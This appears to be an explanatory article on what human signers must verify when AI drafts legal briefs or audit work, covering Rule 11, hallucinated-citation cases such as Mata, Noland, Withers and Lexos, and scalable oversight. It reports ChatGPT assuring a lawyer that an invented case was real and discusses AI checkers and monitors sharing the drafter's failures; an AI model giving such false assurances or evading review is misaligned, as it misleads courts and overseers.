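# Personal certification duties and AI-assisted verification: what a human signer must check when AI drafts the work

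## What a personal signature certifies, and what scalable oversight is

A personal certification duty is a rule that a piece of work has no legal or professional standing until a named person signs for it. Doctors sign diagnoses, accountants certify financial statements, engineers stamp structural plans, and lawyers sign the papers they file in court. These duties are much older than AI, and they still apply when software does the work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) treats them as roles in which a human must own the decision even if AI produces the analysis. Scalable oversight is an area of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI work that is too large or too hard for them to check unaided, usually with help from other AI. Both subjects are relevant when an AI drafts something that a person has to sign.

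A lawyer may have to sign an AI-drafted brief that a second AI has reported to be sound. The California Court of Appeal dealt with a similar case in *Noland v. Land* (2025). The plaintiff's lawyer wrote first drafts of his appeal briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, checked the results for errors with other AI platforms, and filed them without reading them. Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, named those other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok. The law library at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) reported that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fake. The other side's lawyers seem not to have noticed until the judges raised it. The court ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to pay $10,000.

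Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, concluded that AI cannot verify AI. One case cannot establish this, since a lawyer who never read the brief was badly placed to act on any warning the checkers gave. The judges based their decision on the narrower ground that a lawyer must read the authorities he cites, and this lawyer plainly had not.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named person that work meets a standard, or that someone made a stated check. The signer is the person whose signature, seal or countersignature the rule requires. In court, an attestation often needs no separate form. Under the Tennessee courts' *Rule 11.02*, a lawyer certifies a paper by presenting it, whether by signing it, filing it or arguing from it later. When the US Supreme Court decided *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc* (1991), the federal rule made any signature,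 a lawyer's or a client's, a certificate that the signer had read the document and believed it after "reasonable inquiry".

Reasonable inquiry is the amount of checking that a competent person would do in the circumstances before signing. It is less than a guarantee, and it changes with the circumstances. The lawyer in *Noland* said he had not known that AI invents cases. The California Court of Appeal replied that court decisions, the press and the State Bar's November 2023 guidance had made the problem well known. So the profession expects more checking as a tool's failures become better known.

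In principle, good evidence about a tool could also reduce how much a signer must check. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, Williams (2026) cites an American Bar Association ethics opinion that allows a lawyer to verify less where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. He objects that hardly anyone has done this testing. Existing studies cover a few tools on a few tasks, and a lawyer cannot apply their error rates to the document she is checking.

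### Responsibility and performance

Lawyers use "non-delegable" for two different duties. How much a signer can use an AI checker, an AI system that looks for errors in work done by people or machines, depends on which duty applies.

When a responsibility is non-delegable, other people may do the work but the signer answers for it. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a ten-year-old who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson staffed by an independent contractor. Lord Sumption, writing for the UK Supreme Court, explained that where such a duty exists the work "may well be delegable, and usually is", but the duty stays with whoever owed it. The duty can even fall on someone who could not do the work. He quoted a 1938 judgment that a coal mine owner without technical training must hand the technical management to somebody else, and remains responsible however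 competent that person is.

Non-delegable performance is a duty to do the work oneself. If a family commissions a portrait from a particular painter, she cannot send a colleague, even a better one. A signer with this duty must personally check the work or direct it. The Massachusetts sales statute, *Section 2-210*, covers both performance and liability. A party may perform through a delegate unless the other side has a "substantial interest" in having the original party "perform or control" the acts, but the original party remains liable for any breach.

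The duties differ even when the work turns out to be perfect. If every quotation in the *Noland* briefs had been genuine, a lawyer who owed only responsibility would have had nothing to answer for, even though he took a risk by relying on the checkers. A lawyer who owed performance would still have broken his duty when he filed the briefs, because he had not read them.

Many rules combine responsibility with performance. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that the federal rule, as it then stood, did not let a judge penalise a law firm for a paper that one of its partners had signed. The rule's purpose, the majority said, was to bring home to the signer "his personal, nondelegable responsibility". This resembles the school's position, but the opinion also requires performance. A signer cannot rely on a trusted subordinate or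 partner to decide that the paper is sound, because by signing he represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment".

*Noland* has a similar mixture. Borrowing from a federal court in Florida, the judges held that attorneys must "carefully check every case citation, fact, and argument" and cannot delegate that role to AI. They compared AI with a law clerk or an intern, whose drafts a competent lawyer would also check, so lawyers may still use AI for drafting. New York's court advisers took almost the same position on judges, who, as Williams reports, may delegate drafting but not judgment.

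These formulas don't specify what the signer may base her own judgment on. A senior lawyer has always been able to form a view partly from a junior's account of a case. Using an AI checker's output in the same way raises the same question about what she may rely on, and calling the duty "non-delegable" does not settle it.

### What a signature can vouch for

A signature can certify that the output is right, that the signer or someone else followed a stated process, or that the signer directed the work. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

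Clients and courts most want a signature to certify that the output is right: the cases exist, the accounts are accurate, the beam will hold. Drafters of rules usually soften this to a statement of belief after inquiry, because no signer can promise more. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, which appear on the page, from errors of omission, where something that should be there is missing. A reader can catch an invented case by looking it up, but can find a controlling precedent that the draft omits only by redoing the research. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot, even in principle, discharge a duty that covers omissions. An AI checker that only reads the draft has the same limit, though one that repeats the research might not.

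A signer who certifies a process promises less than one who certifies the work itself. New York's Part 161, in force since June 2026, includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Under it, a person who files an AI-assisted paper must review it carefully and independently make sure that it contains nothing fabricated, and the signature certifies that the review took place. Such a promise is easy to audit but weak evidence that the work is correct. Williams observes that a signer can discharge the duty "in form only", since a certificate records the review without showing whether it worked. He cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

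An engineer who seals work certifies that they directed it. This is usually called responsible charge, meaning direct control and personal supervision of the work. The engineer must have had responsible charge before sealing the work, so reading the finished product, however carefully, cannot substitute for it.

When AI agents do the work, a signer's certification can be true and still mean little. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all of this without understanding what Claude produced.

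Signatures often combine these claims. The certificate in *Business Guides* covered a process (the signer read the paper and inquired) and a belief about the output. A favourable report from an AI checker supports only the belief. It cannot show that the lawyer read the paper or who directed the work.

### Why human checking falls behind, and how AI might help

Bodkin and colleagues give two definitions of scalable oversight. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively when training AI. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The later definition adds the concern that human ability, as well as human attention, may be too limited.

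*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes both shortages in practice. An AI agent may act faster than a person can review, or it may work outside the reviewer's expertise. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume is on course to overwhelm human checkers long before difficulty does, and they cite software as evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives figures for GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. Programmers and their tools recorded about a billion changes there in 2025, and by mid-2026 the rate was 275 million a week. A competent engineer could understand most of those changes, given time. According to the same report, human review had already become the constraint inside Anthropic.

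AI help can close the gap only if judging a specific criticism is easier than finding the fault unaided. Suppose a brief has forty citations, six of them bad, and reading one case properly takes half an hour. Checking everything would take the lawyer twenty hours. An AI checker flags eight citations, five of which are bad. She reads those eight in four hours, and one bad citation goes to the court. The checker's recall, the share of real errors that it finds, is five in six. She has saved sixteen hours, but her only evidence that the other thirty-two citations are sound is that the checker, which can miss errors, did not flag them.

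Researchers have proposed many refinements, from splitting a hard judgment into easier parts to having two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. All of them keep a person involved but try to reduce what that person has to decide. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using these research protocols in production. Companies use simpler methods. Anthropic, for instance, has Claude automatically review every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

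The standing objection to using an AI checker is that it may fail in the same way as the AI drafter. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an article on legal accountability for AI agents, argues that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that spotting a problem does not by itself prevent it. A person who approves the work just because the checker flagged nothing adds no check of their own. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking.

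### What a required signer does to such a system

Requiring a named signer may keep human oversight from becoming a formality. Someone with her name on the page and money at stake has a reason to examine the work even when the checker reports no problems. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this incentive in *Pavelic*, reasoning that it is strongest when the penalty falls on one person, with no firm to share it. Justice Marshall dissented on whether firms should escape the penalty, but he too saw a use in the individual signature, which lets a court find one person who knows what is in the document, even months or years later. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. That result concerns people who *felt* accountable, however, and signing a hundred times a day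 may not produce that feeling.

The opposite worry is that AI will produce drafts faster than a signer can check them. A signer who has six hours a day for reading and needs half an hour per document can honestly sign twelve a day. If she receives 120 AI drafts a day and keeps her standard, 108 of them wait, and the whole system runs at the speed of one reader. If she signs all 120, each gets three minutes, though to an outsider her signature looks the same as it would after a full check. This is nominal review, meaning a review that is recorded as done but could not have caught the errors it was meant to catch.

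*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. For AI research projects, they think it unreasonable to expect one named individual to answer for every aspect, and they ask only that the responsible people collectively understand the work. Most certification duties, however, require a single named individual.

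Both accounts could be right about the same signer. Liability can make her want to check, but it cannot give her more time or show her what the draft omits. An AI checker might partly make up for the lack of time by directing her three minutes to the passages most likely to be wrong. Whether those three minutes amount to reasonable inquiry or nominal review depends on the share of errors the checker catches, and on whether the rule requires her to answer for the work or to check it herself.

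## Signing a court filing that AI helped to draft

In American federal courts, the phrase "reasonable inquiry" comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs nearly every paper filed in a civil case. Its drafters had careless and dishonest humans in mind and last changed its substance in 1993, but judges now apply the same words to briefs that AI drafted.

### What the signature certifies

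Rule 11(a) of the *Rules of Civil Procedure* requires at least one attorney of record to sign each paper in her own name. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. If nobody signs, the court must strike the paper unless someone promptly fixes the omission. Discovery papers, such as requests for documents, are covered by a separate rule with its own certificate.

Rule 11(b) gives the signature its meaning. Whoever presents a paper certifies four things, to the best of her belief after a reasonable inquiry:

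- **11(b)(1):** the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassing the other side or running up its costs.
- **11(b)(2):** existing law supports the legal arguments, or the signer has a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law.
- **11(b)(3):** the factual claims have evidence behind them. A claim without evidence yet may stay in if the signer labels it as one that further investigation will probably support.
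- **11(b)(4):** the denials of fact rest on evidence or, if so labelled, on a reasonable lack of information.

An invented case falls mostly under 11(b)(2), but the fit is awkward because that clause covers legal arguments and doesn't mention citations. A lawyer can attach a fake case to a correct statement of law. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi decided in June 2026, the city's lead lawyer stressed that her legal propositions were right even though her cases did not exist. Judge Sharion Aycock gave her no credit, quoting an Alabama judge who had called the same coincidence a "stroke of pure luck". A magistrate judge in Florida has proposed addressing this with a fifth certificate, that the authorities exist and are accurately cited (Barksdale, in *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21*).

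A lawyer also certifies a court filing by arguing from it later, so a lawyer who learns after submitting it that a citation is false and keeps relying on that citation commits a new violation.

### How much inquiry is reasonable

Before 1983, Rule 11 required little more than good faith from a signer. The advisory committee that drafts the rules then concluded that the rule had not deterred abuse. It substituted a standard of reasonableness under the circumstances and dropped wilfulness as a condition for discipline. In 1993 it explained that an objective standard should eliminate the "empty-head pure-heart" justification for frivolous arguments.

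That history rules out the most common excuse in AI cases, ignorance of the risk. The plaintiff's lawyer in *Withers* told Judge Aycock that she hadn't known what a hallucinated case was. The judge did not believe her, but believing her would have made little difference, because the federal appeals court above Judge Aycock's had already ruled that such ignorance was no longer an excuse.

The 1983 committee listed circumstances that bear on reasonableness, including how much time the signer had, whether she had to rely on a client for the facts, whether the paper was based on a plausible view of the law, and whether she depended on another lawyer. It told judges to avoid hindsight and ask what was reasonable to believe when the signer submitted the paper.

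A lawyer with an emergency motion due tonight may reasonably file it without fully investigating a complicated business history. Time pressure should be less of an excuse for failing to check that a cited case exists, since that takes only a minute or two.

Dependence on another member of the bar is the factor closest to relying on an AI checker. But the committee was writing about people who could lose their licences, and even dependence on people has helped signers little, as the cases below show. Some judges do not accept a software check in place of a human one. Robertson (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Oklahoma, says in his guideline for cases before him, *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, that reasonable inquiry requires "human verification of cited authority" and that automated output alone is insufficient. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has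 said that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", according to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*. For citations, at least, these courts treat checking as a duty that the signer cannot delegate. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 is less strict.

### The signer and the firm

*Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* began when a television actor accused Marvel of infringing his copyright in a film script. Marvel produced contracts in which the actor had sold his rights. His lawyer then signed a complaint alleging that someone had forged the actor's signature, as Kleefeld on Comics' *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (2024) recounts. The trial court penalised the law firm, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that penalty in 1989. The rule required a signature in the attorney's individual name, so the Court read "the person who signed" to mean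 that individual, even if he had signed on the firm's behalf.

The 1993 amendment reversed this result but did not change the signer's own duty. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, a court must now hold a firm jointly responsible for a violation by its partner, associate or employee. The committee said it wanted to remove the restriction in *Pavelic*, but it still described the signer's responsibility to the court as nondelegable.

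The committee held the firm responsible too because the firm has time to withdraw or correct the paper before a sanctions motion is filed. A party seeking sanctions must serve its motion on the other side and then wait 21 days before filing it. The committee also allowed judges to look beyond the signer to anyone who helped cause the violation, such as institutions that restrict their lawyers' discretion. A firm that set drafting quotas around an AI tool and left no time for checking might fit that description.

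The 21-day grace period does little to protect a lawyer who has cited invented cases, because it applies only to an opponent's motion. A judge can instead order the lawyer to "show cause" (explain why the court should not punish her) without any grace period. The judges in *Withers* and in the Kansas and Delaware cases below all did this.

### Checking a brief before signing it

Rule 11 prescribes no procedure, so the sequence below is based on how filings have gone wrong. One brief is a good test of the sequence because the judge reviewed its citations and recorded what was wrong with each. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2026), the expert for Lexos, the patent owner, left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked the court to exclude his evidence. Lexos replied in this brief that courts leave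 such slips to cross-examination. One of its lawyers had used generative AI to research and draft the brief, and Judge Julie Robinson listed eleven faults in it.

**The signer opens each cited authority**, using the citation in the draft to look up every case and statute in a legal database or on a court's website. This immediately exposes invented cases. Lexos had twice cited *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, whose docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Judge Robinson herself had handled. The lookup also exposes real cases that are mislabeled. Lexos presented a Delaware trial court's 2013 decision as a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for patents, which would carry far more weight. Opening the authorities would have caught these two of the eleven faults, but it does not catch errors in how a draft uses a real case.

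Nobody took this step in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), which Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, calls the first federal case to address AI hallucinations in a legal filing. One lawyer did the research with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed the result without looking up the cases. The lawyer who did the research asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. Choe-Groves, in *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (2026), recalls that the lawyers stood by the fake opinions after the court had questioned them in its orders, and that one lawyer kept silent although he knew he couldn't find the full text of a case.

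The signer **confirms each quotation** by searching the opinion for the exact words. Seven more of the Lexos faults fail this check. In one, the words were genuine but came from a different case, the Supreme Court's leading decision on expert evidence. The check takes seconds per quotation, and software can do most of it. It misses paraphrases, which have no exact words to search for, and accurate quotations taken from a dissent or from a judge's summary of the losing argument.

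**Confirm the holding.** The signer now has to read the cases, which takes up most of the checking time. She needs to know what the court decided, on what facts, and whether that supports the sentence in the draft. The last two Lexos faults show up only at this step, because the cases were real and the draft invented no quotations from them. For example, Lexos cited one appeal to support the claim that excluding an expert is a drastic remedy, but the court in that appeal had reversed a trial judge for *admitting* an expert without adequate findings.

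Reading the case also changes how the signer corrects a false quotation. Lexos had invented a sentence from *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* saying that courts should not exclude an expert merely for using the wrong definition. In the real case, the appeals court upheld the exclusion of expert evidence for that reason. A lawyer who found the false quotation by text search, deleted it and kept the citation would still have cited the case for the opposite of what it held.

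A similar case arose in the Delaware Court of Chancery, a state court whose Rule 11 is nearly identical. A lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in January 2026 after using a generative AI tool to revise it. Five days later, the opponents reported invented citations and quotations. He filed a correction the next day and attributed the lapse in checking to a paralegal's review. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that counsel had "merely deleted quotation marks" and kept the false descriptions. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for a principle about fiduciaries whose finances align with their company's, though *Perconti* concerns the use of corporate money for personal benefit.

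Vice Chancellor Will ordered the lawyer and the firm to explain themselves. She had not yet decided on sanctions, but her questions show what a signer would want to have on record. She asked who wrote the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal received, which database the checkers used, and whether the lawyer personally read the opinions before filing the correction. Citation checks also have to follow the last AI edit, because an AI tool can damage citations while polishing prose.

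**The signer should check that each case is still good law.** A citator lists later decisions that cite a case and flags those that reverse, overrule or criticise it. Running each case through one catches authorities that were good law when decided but no longer are. An AI model may describe such a case accurately but miss the reversal, since its training data can contain the old decision and little about what happened later. None of the eleven Lexos faults was of this kind. Citators miss cases that a later court has undermined without naming them, and their editors sometimes misjudge how much of a decision a criticism affects.

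**The next step is to look for contrary authority.** So far the signer has worked from citations in the draft. Now she starts from the legal question and searches for decisions against her position. This is the only step aimed at errors of omission. Professional conduct rules require a lawyer to tell the court about controlling authority directly against her client if her opponent has not. She can never be sure the search is complete, because finding nothing may mean that no contrary case exists or that she searched badly. AI research tools could help by suggesting places to look, but each case they suggest has to go through the earlier checks.

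**The signer should check every factual statement against the record** and find the page of testimony, exhibit or admission that supports it. Lawyers who worry about fake cases may skip this step. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that in *Ledoux v. Outliers*, a July 2026 decision from Washington State, the court found dozens of inaccurate factual and legal citations, and that two expert reports the lawyer submitted had similar errors. This check won't reveal that a witness lied or that the file is missing a document.

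The record against which a signer checks a draft includes the client's own earlier arguments. In *Disruptive Resources*, a patent case, counsel used an AI system called Strongsuit to outline a reply brief and pull supporting statements from a deposition. The draft proposed a meaning for a patent term that differed from the one his client had been advancing. He "jumped from section to section" while editing and missed the page that contained it. The legal authorities he cited were real, so a citation check would not have caught the error. Judge Choe-Groves declined to sanction him, mainly because he had disclosed the mistake quickly and candidly, but the other side had already spent time answering an argument that nobody meant to make. Someone who knew the case would probably have caught the error by reading the brief straight through.

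### Written policies and extra signatures

Law firms have mostly responded to AI errors by writing policies, and courts have long relied on more than one lawyer signing, but neither prevented the errors in *Withers*.

A lawyer and a Mississippi city were in a dispute over legal fees, and both sides cited invented authorities in their filings. The court itself discovered six, four in the city's papers and two in the plaintiff's, and Judge Aycock had to cancel the trial.

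The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm. The firm had bought research software about ninety days before the court's order to show cause, and then adopted its verification policy. Judge Aycock also found that the software was built for the states where the firm usually practised, and that the partner knew Mississippi was not one of them. She used it for Mississippi law anyway and checked nothing. The policy counted against her as evidence that she had known the risk and acted in bad faith.

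EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* concludes from *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case about prison conditions, that institutional rules alone offer no protection when individual lawyers ignore them. That describes both cases well. Neither case shows that policies are useless, though, because courts don't see the invented citations that a firm's checks catch before filing.

The Texas policy apparently depended on each lawyer remembering to follow it. A firm could instead refuse to file a brief until someone had put a copy of every cited case in the folder. Judge Aycock demanded such copies afterward. A lawyer cannot supply a copy of a case that does not exist, so this requirement would have caught all six invented cases, but it would not catch a real case that the brief misdescribed.

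The plaintiff's lawyer practised alone and had no policy. She apologised at a hearing in January 2026, but in March she filed two more documents that cited nonexistent authorities, this time in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. Being publicly confronted by a judge evidently did not change how she worked. The episode does not show whether sanctions would have, because Judge Aycock had not yet penalised her.

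Each side also had local counsel. A lawyer from another state usually needs the court's permission to appear in a single case, and often needs a locally admitted lawyer to join her. Courts expect the local lawyer to make sure the visiting lawyer follows the rules. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.com Inc*, Kearney (2026) writes that members of his court's bar in Pennsylvania swear to ensure that out-of-town counsel comply. The eight fake citations in that case came from a product the judge called one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", as quoted in Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026), so supervision is still necessary when a lawyer uses a respected product.

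In *Withers*, one local lawyer had discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague but never checked the citations. The other had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read, and he didn't know she was submitting the filings at issue. Neither knew AI was involved. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi found that both had been careless but had not acted in bad faith, and held that they had violated Rule 11. Judge Aycock called the case a prime example of the danger of "serving as a rubberstamp".

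*Lexos* had five living signatories. A sixth lawyer, who had led the case until he died in October 2024, was still on the court's list more than a year later. The lawyer who wrote the faulty brief did not verify the AI's output. His mother and aunt had been hospitalised, and both died that summer. A second lawyer had drafted parts of a companion brief. The new lead lawyer never looked at either document, and Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that another signatory hadn't read them either. The local lawyer in Kansas received both drafts on the day they were due and read them in full. No citation stood out to him, and he relied on the drafters to get the citations right, although he had found a citation error in an earlier brief in the same case.

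The five lawyers' signatures did not represent five independent checks. The local lawyer relied on the drafters, the lead lawyer relied on everyone, and the drafter relied on AI. If all five had checked independently, each with an even chance of spotting a false quotation, it would have gotten past all of them about 3% of the time. Judge Robinson held that all five had violated the rule, then based sanctions on each lawyer's role and released one from any further penalty. Overstock's lawyers found the errors. They had a motive to look and no reason to trust the people who wrote the brief.

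The Kansas lawyer's experience is more worrying for anyone who hopes that careful reading will be enough, because he read every word. A fabricated quotation reads smoothly and supports the argument, so someone who reads only the filing sees no sign that it is fake.

### New York's rule and people without lawyers

Part 161, New York's rule on AI, covers civil and criminal cases across the state's courts. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), courts should not prohibit the use of AI in preparing briefs, affidavits, pleadings and similar papers. They also should not require anyone to disclose it, since the ordinary duties apply whether or not the filer used AI. The policy does not cover evidence.

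The optional model rule is stricter. Under it, anyone using an AI tool is expected to understand what the tool can and cannot do. The rule also adds a second certificate, beyond the one about careful review, stating that the paper contains no fabricated or fictitious content.

On its face, that second certificate goes further than Rule 11, under which a federal signer certifies a belief formed after reasonable inquiry. The New York model has no such qualification, so a lawyer who diligently reviewed forty citations but missed one fabricated citation would have signed a false certificate, although the court would keep its discretion over whether to punish her. The model is narrower in another respect, because it targets fabrication and it is unclear whether a wrong description of a real case counts. A signer could open every authority, confirm every quotation and arguably satisfy the AI-specific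 part of the rule without checking what the cases decided. Her older duties on frivolous arguments and candour would have to cover misdescribed cases.

The model rule binds every "attorney or party", which includes people who represent themselves. The New York State Unified Court System (2026) mentioned only attorneys when it described the duty in its June notice of the change, so a self-represented litigant who relied on the notice could easily miss that the rule applies to them too. Someone without legal training can meet part of the duty. Many opinions are free online, and anyone can search one for a quotation. Working out what a case decided is much harder, and the main citators charge for access.

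The federal rule addresses this difference explicitly. Its 1983 committee kept the same standard for unrepresented people but noted that judges could allow for their circumstances, and the 1993 committee listed legal training among the factors to consider when choosing a sanction. Robertson takes a similar approach in Oklahoma. New York's model has no comparable provision, so leniency there depends on the individual judge. A strict reading could be hard on people who turned to AI because they couldn't afford a lawyer. They are also the least able to tell when its answer is wrong, and their mistakes burden their opponents and the courts.

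### England after *Ayinde*

English law imposes much the same duty without an equivalent of Rule 11. A party to a civil claim signs a "statement of truth" about the facts, but no similar certificate covers the legal authorities. The lawyer's duty to check those authorities comes from professional codes and the court's inherent power to supervise the lawyers who appear before it.

The High Court used that power in *Ayinde v. Haringey*, decided in June 2025 together with a second case. In *Ayinde*, a barrister challenging a London council over housing had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to draft the document, and the court did not accept her account of where the cases came from. In the second case, a claim against a Qatari bank, the client had done legal research with AI, and his solicitor relied on it and submitted it to the court without checking it. Eighteen of the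 forty-five authorities cited did not exist.

The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they did the research themselves or are relying on someone else's. They considered the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, and referred the lawyers to their regulators.

The English judges' remarks about management are the most relevant to the American cases. The judges thought the existing guidance on AI misuse was not enough on its own. They called for practical measures from the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers, and warned that in later cases the court would ask whether those leaders had met their responsibilities. The 1993 amendment makes an American firm share liability after a violation, whereas the English judges were asking about supervision beforehand. Vice Chancellor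 Will did much the same when she demanded Richards Layton's policies and training records.

Later in 2025, an immigration tribunal applied *Ayinde* to a barrister who had relied on a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision, and it referred him to his regulator. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on English civil procedure, has since consulted on whether the rules should expressly address the use of AI to prepare court documents.

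### Counting the failures

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. The list passed a thousand entries in the first half of 2026 and has kept growing. It covers many countries and includes cases involving lawyers and people who represented themselves. It is good evidence that the problem is widespread and has continued since *Mata*.

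A count of bad filings can't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. A thousand bad filings would be a failure rate of 1% if the total were 100,000, but 0.01% if it were ten million. New York's decision not to require disclosure, and similar choices by judges such as Robertson, make the total harder to find, though they may be sensible for other reasons.

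The growth of the list is hard to interpret for the same reason. More lawyers may be using AI, or opponents may have learned to look for its mistakes. The count could rise even if signers were taking more care with each filing. The missing total also weakens any claim about whether Rule 11 deters this conduct, the question Rodriguez takes up.

Charlotin's database also includes only errors that someone noticed. Anyone who looks up an invented case can easily show that it doesn't exist, but a subtly wrong description of a real case may pass as ordinary advocacy, and an omitted precedent leaves no citation to check. The database therefore probably undercounts the errors that take the most legal skill to find.

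A court could get a better estimate by drawing a few hundred filings at random, having lawyers check every citation and how each case is described, and asking the signers in confidence whether they used AI. Including filings written without AI would be just as important, because lawyers misdescribed cases long before they had AI.

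## Signing an audit opinion or a company's accounts

Courts expect a lawyer to look up every case she cites, but an audit partner cannot check every transaction behind a company's accounts, because a large company may record millions a year. She examines few of them herself and relies on a team, which has traditionally tested only a sample. Auditors probably have more practice than members of any other profession in signing for work they did not do themselves, and their rules set out in detail what the signer must do instead.

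In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing public companies, and it inspects and disciplines audit firms. Congress created the board in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Its standards need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market.

### What an audit opinion promises

An audit opinion states whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, "in all material respects". The company's managers prepare the accounts and are responsible for them. The auditor must plan and carry out enough work to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), which contains the board's rewrite of its general standards, explains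 that this is "a high level of assurance" but not absolute, because of the nature of audit evidence and of fraud. Unlike a lawyer's duty of reasonable inquiry, which concerns how much checking she did, reasonable assurance concerns how confident the auditor must be after checking.

A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would probably think that it changed the overall picture. Auditors turn this into an amount of money when they plan the work. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, so the threshold might be $5 million for a company that earns $100 million before tax. The team then sets lower limits for individual accounts, since several small errors can add up to a material one. An error below the threshold can still be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

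An audit partner can honestly sign for accounts that she knows contain mistakes, as long as she has good grounds to think they add up to only a small amount. A lawyer has no such allowance for invented cases. An AI checker that misses a few errors is therefore less of a problem for the auditor, provided those errors are small and unconnected, though in a fraud they may be large and connected.

Sampling is the other reason the promise is limited. To test sales, the team might draw 60 of the pump maker's two million invoices at random and compare each with the customer's order and the shipping record. It then uses the errors in those 60 to estimate the error in the rest. The estimate may be wrong because the 60 happened to be unrepresentative, a possibility auditors call sampling risk. But the sample still provides some evidence about the invoices nobody opened, because every invoice had the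 same chance of selection.

### From the plan to the signature

The team plans its work around the areas where a material error is most likely. At the pump maker, these might be sales recorded in the last week of December and the estimated cost of warranty repairs, which the team would test more than the office rent.

The team then needs enough relevant and reliable evidence. A balance that a bank confirms directly to the auditor is more reliable than a printout from the company. What a test can find also depends on where it starts. Checking recorded invoices against shipments can reveal sales that never happened, but not debts that the company left out. To find such omissions, auditors have to start outside the ledger, and they routinely do this, for example by examining payments the company made after the end of the year.

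Under the auditing standard AS 1201, the partner may delegate the tests, and even part of the supervision, but she remains responsible for the whole audit. Team members must know what they are testing and why, and must bring significant problems to her. Someone senior must review their work to check whether they did it and whether the results support their conclusions. Riskier areas and less experienced staff require closer supervision.

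The board's older standards also required firms to match tasks to people's abilities, so that staff could evaluate the evidence. This requirement is hard to apply to an AI tool, because its abilities may be less predictable than a trainee's. For example, a tool might match ten thousand invoices correctly and then misread an important lease.

AS 1000, the general standard the board adopted in 2024, requires due professional care, which covers skill and diligence. Related amendments state explicitly that the partner owes this care when she supervises and reviews. So she cannot delegate responsibility for any of the audit, and she must do a small part of the work herself. An assistant can count the pumps in the warehouse, but the partner must decide whether the evidence as a whole supports the opinion.

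Due care includes professional skepticism. Under the older wording, which the SEC's notice summarizes, an auditor must not settle for weak evidence just because she believes the managers are honest. The same reasoning should apply to her trust in a tool that has usually been right.

AS 1215 requires audit **documentation** to let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did, what it found and what it concluded. It must also show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and when. In the Delaware case, Vice Chancellor Will ordered a law firm to reconstruct this kind of information after its brief went wrong, whereas an audit team must have it on file in advance. The 2024 amendments cut the deadline for completing the file from 45 to 14 days after the report's release, partly to reduce the opportunity to alter it, though the SEC (2024) gave smaller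 firms longer to adapt. A reviewer can still initial work after only a nominal review, which the file may not reveal.

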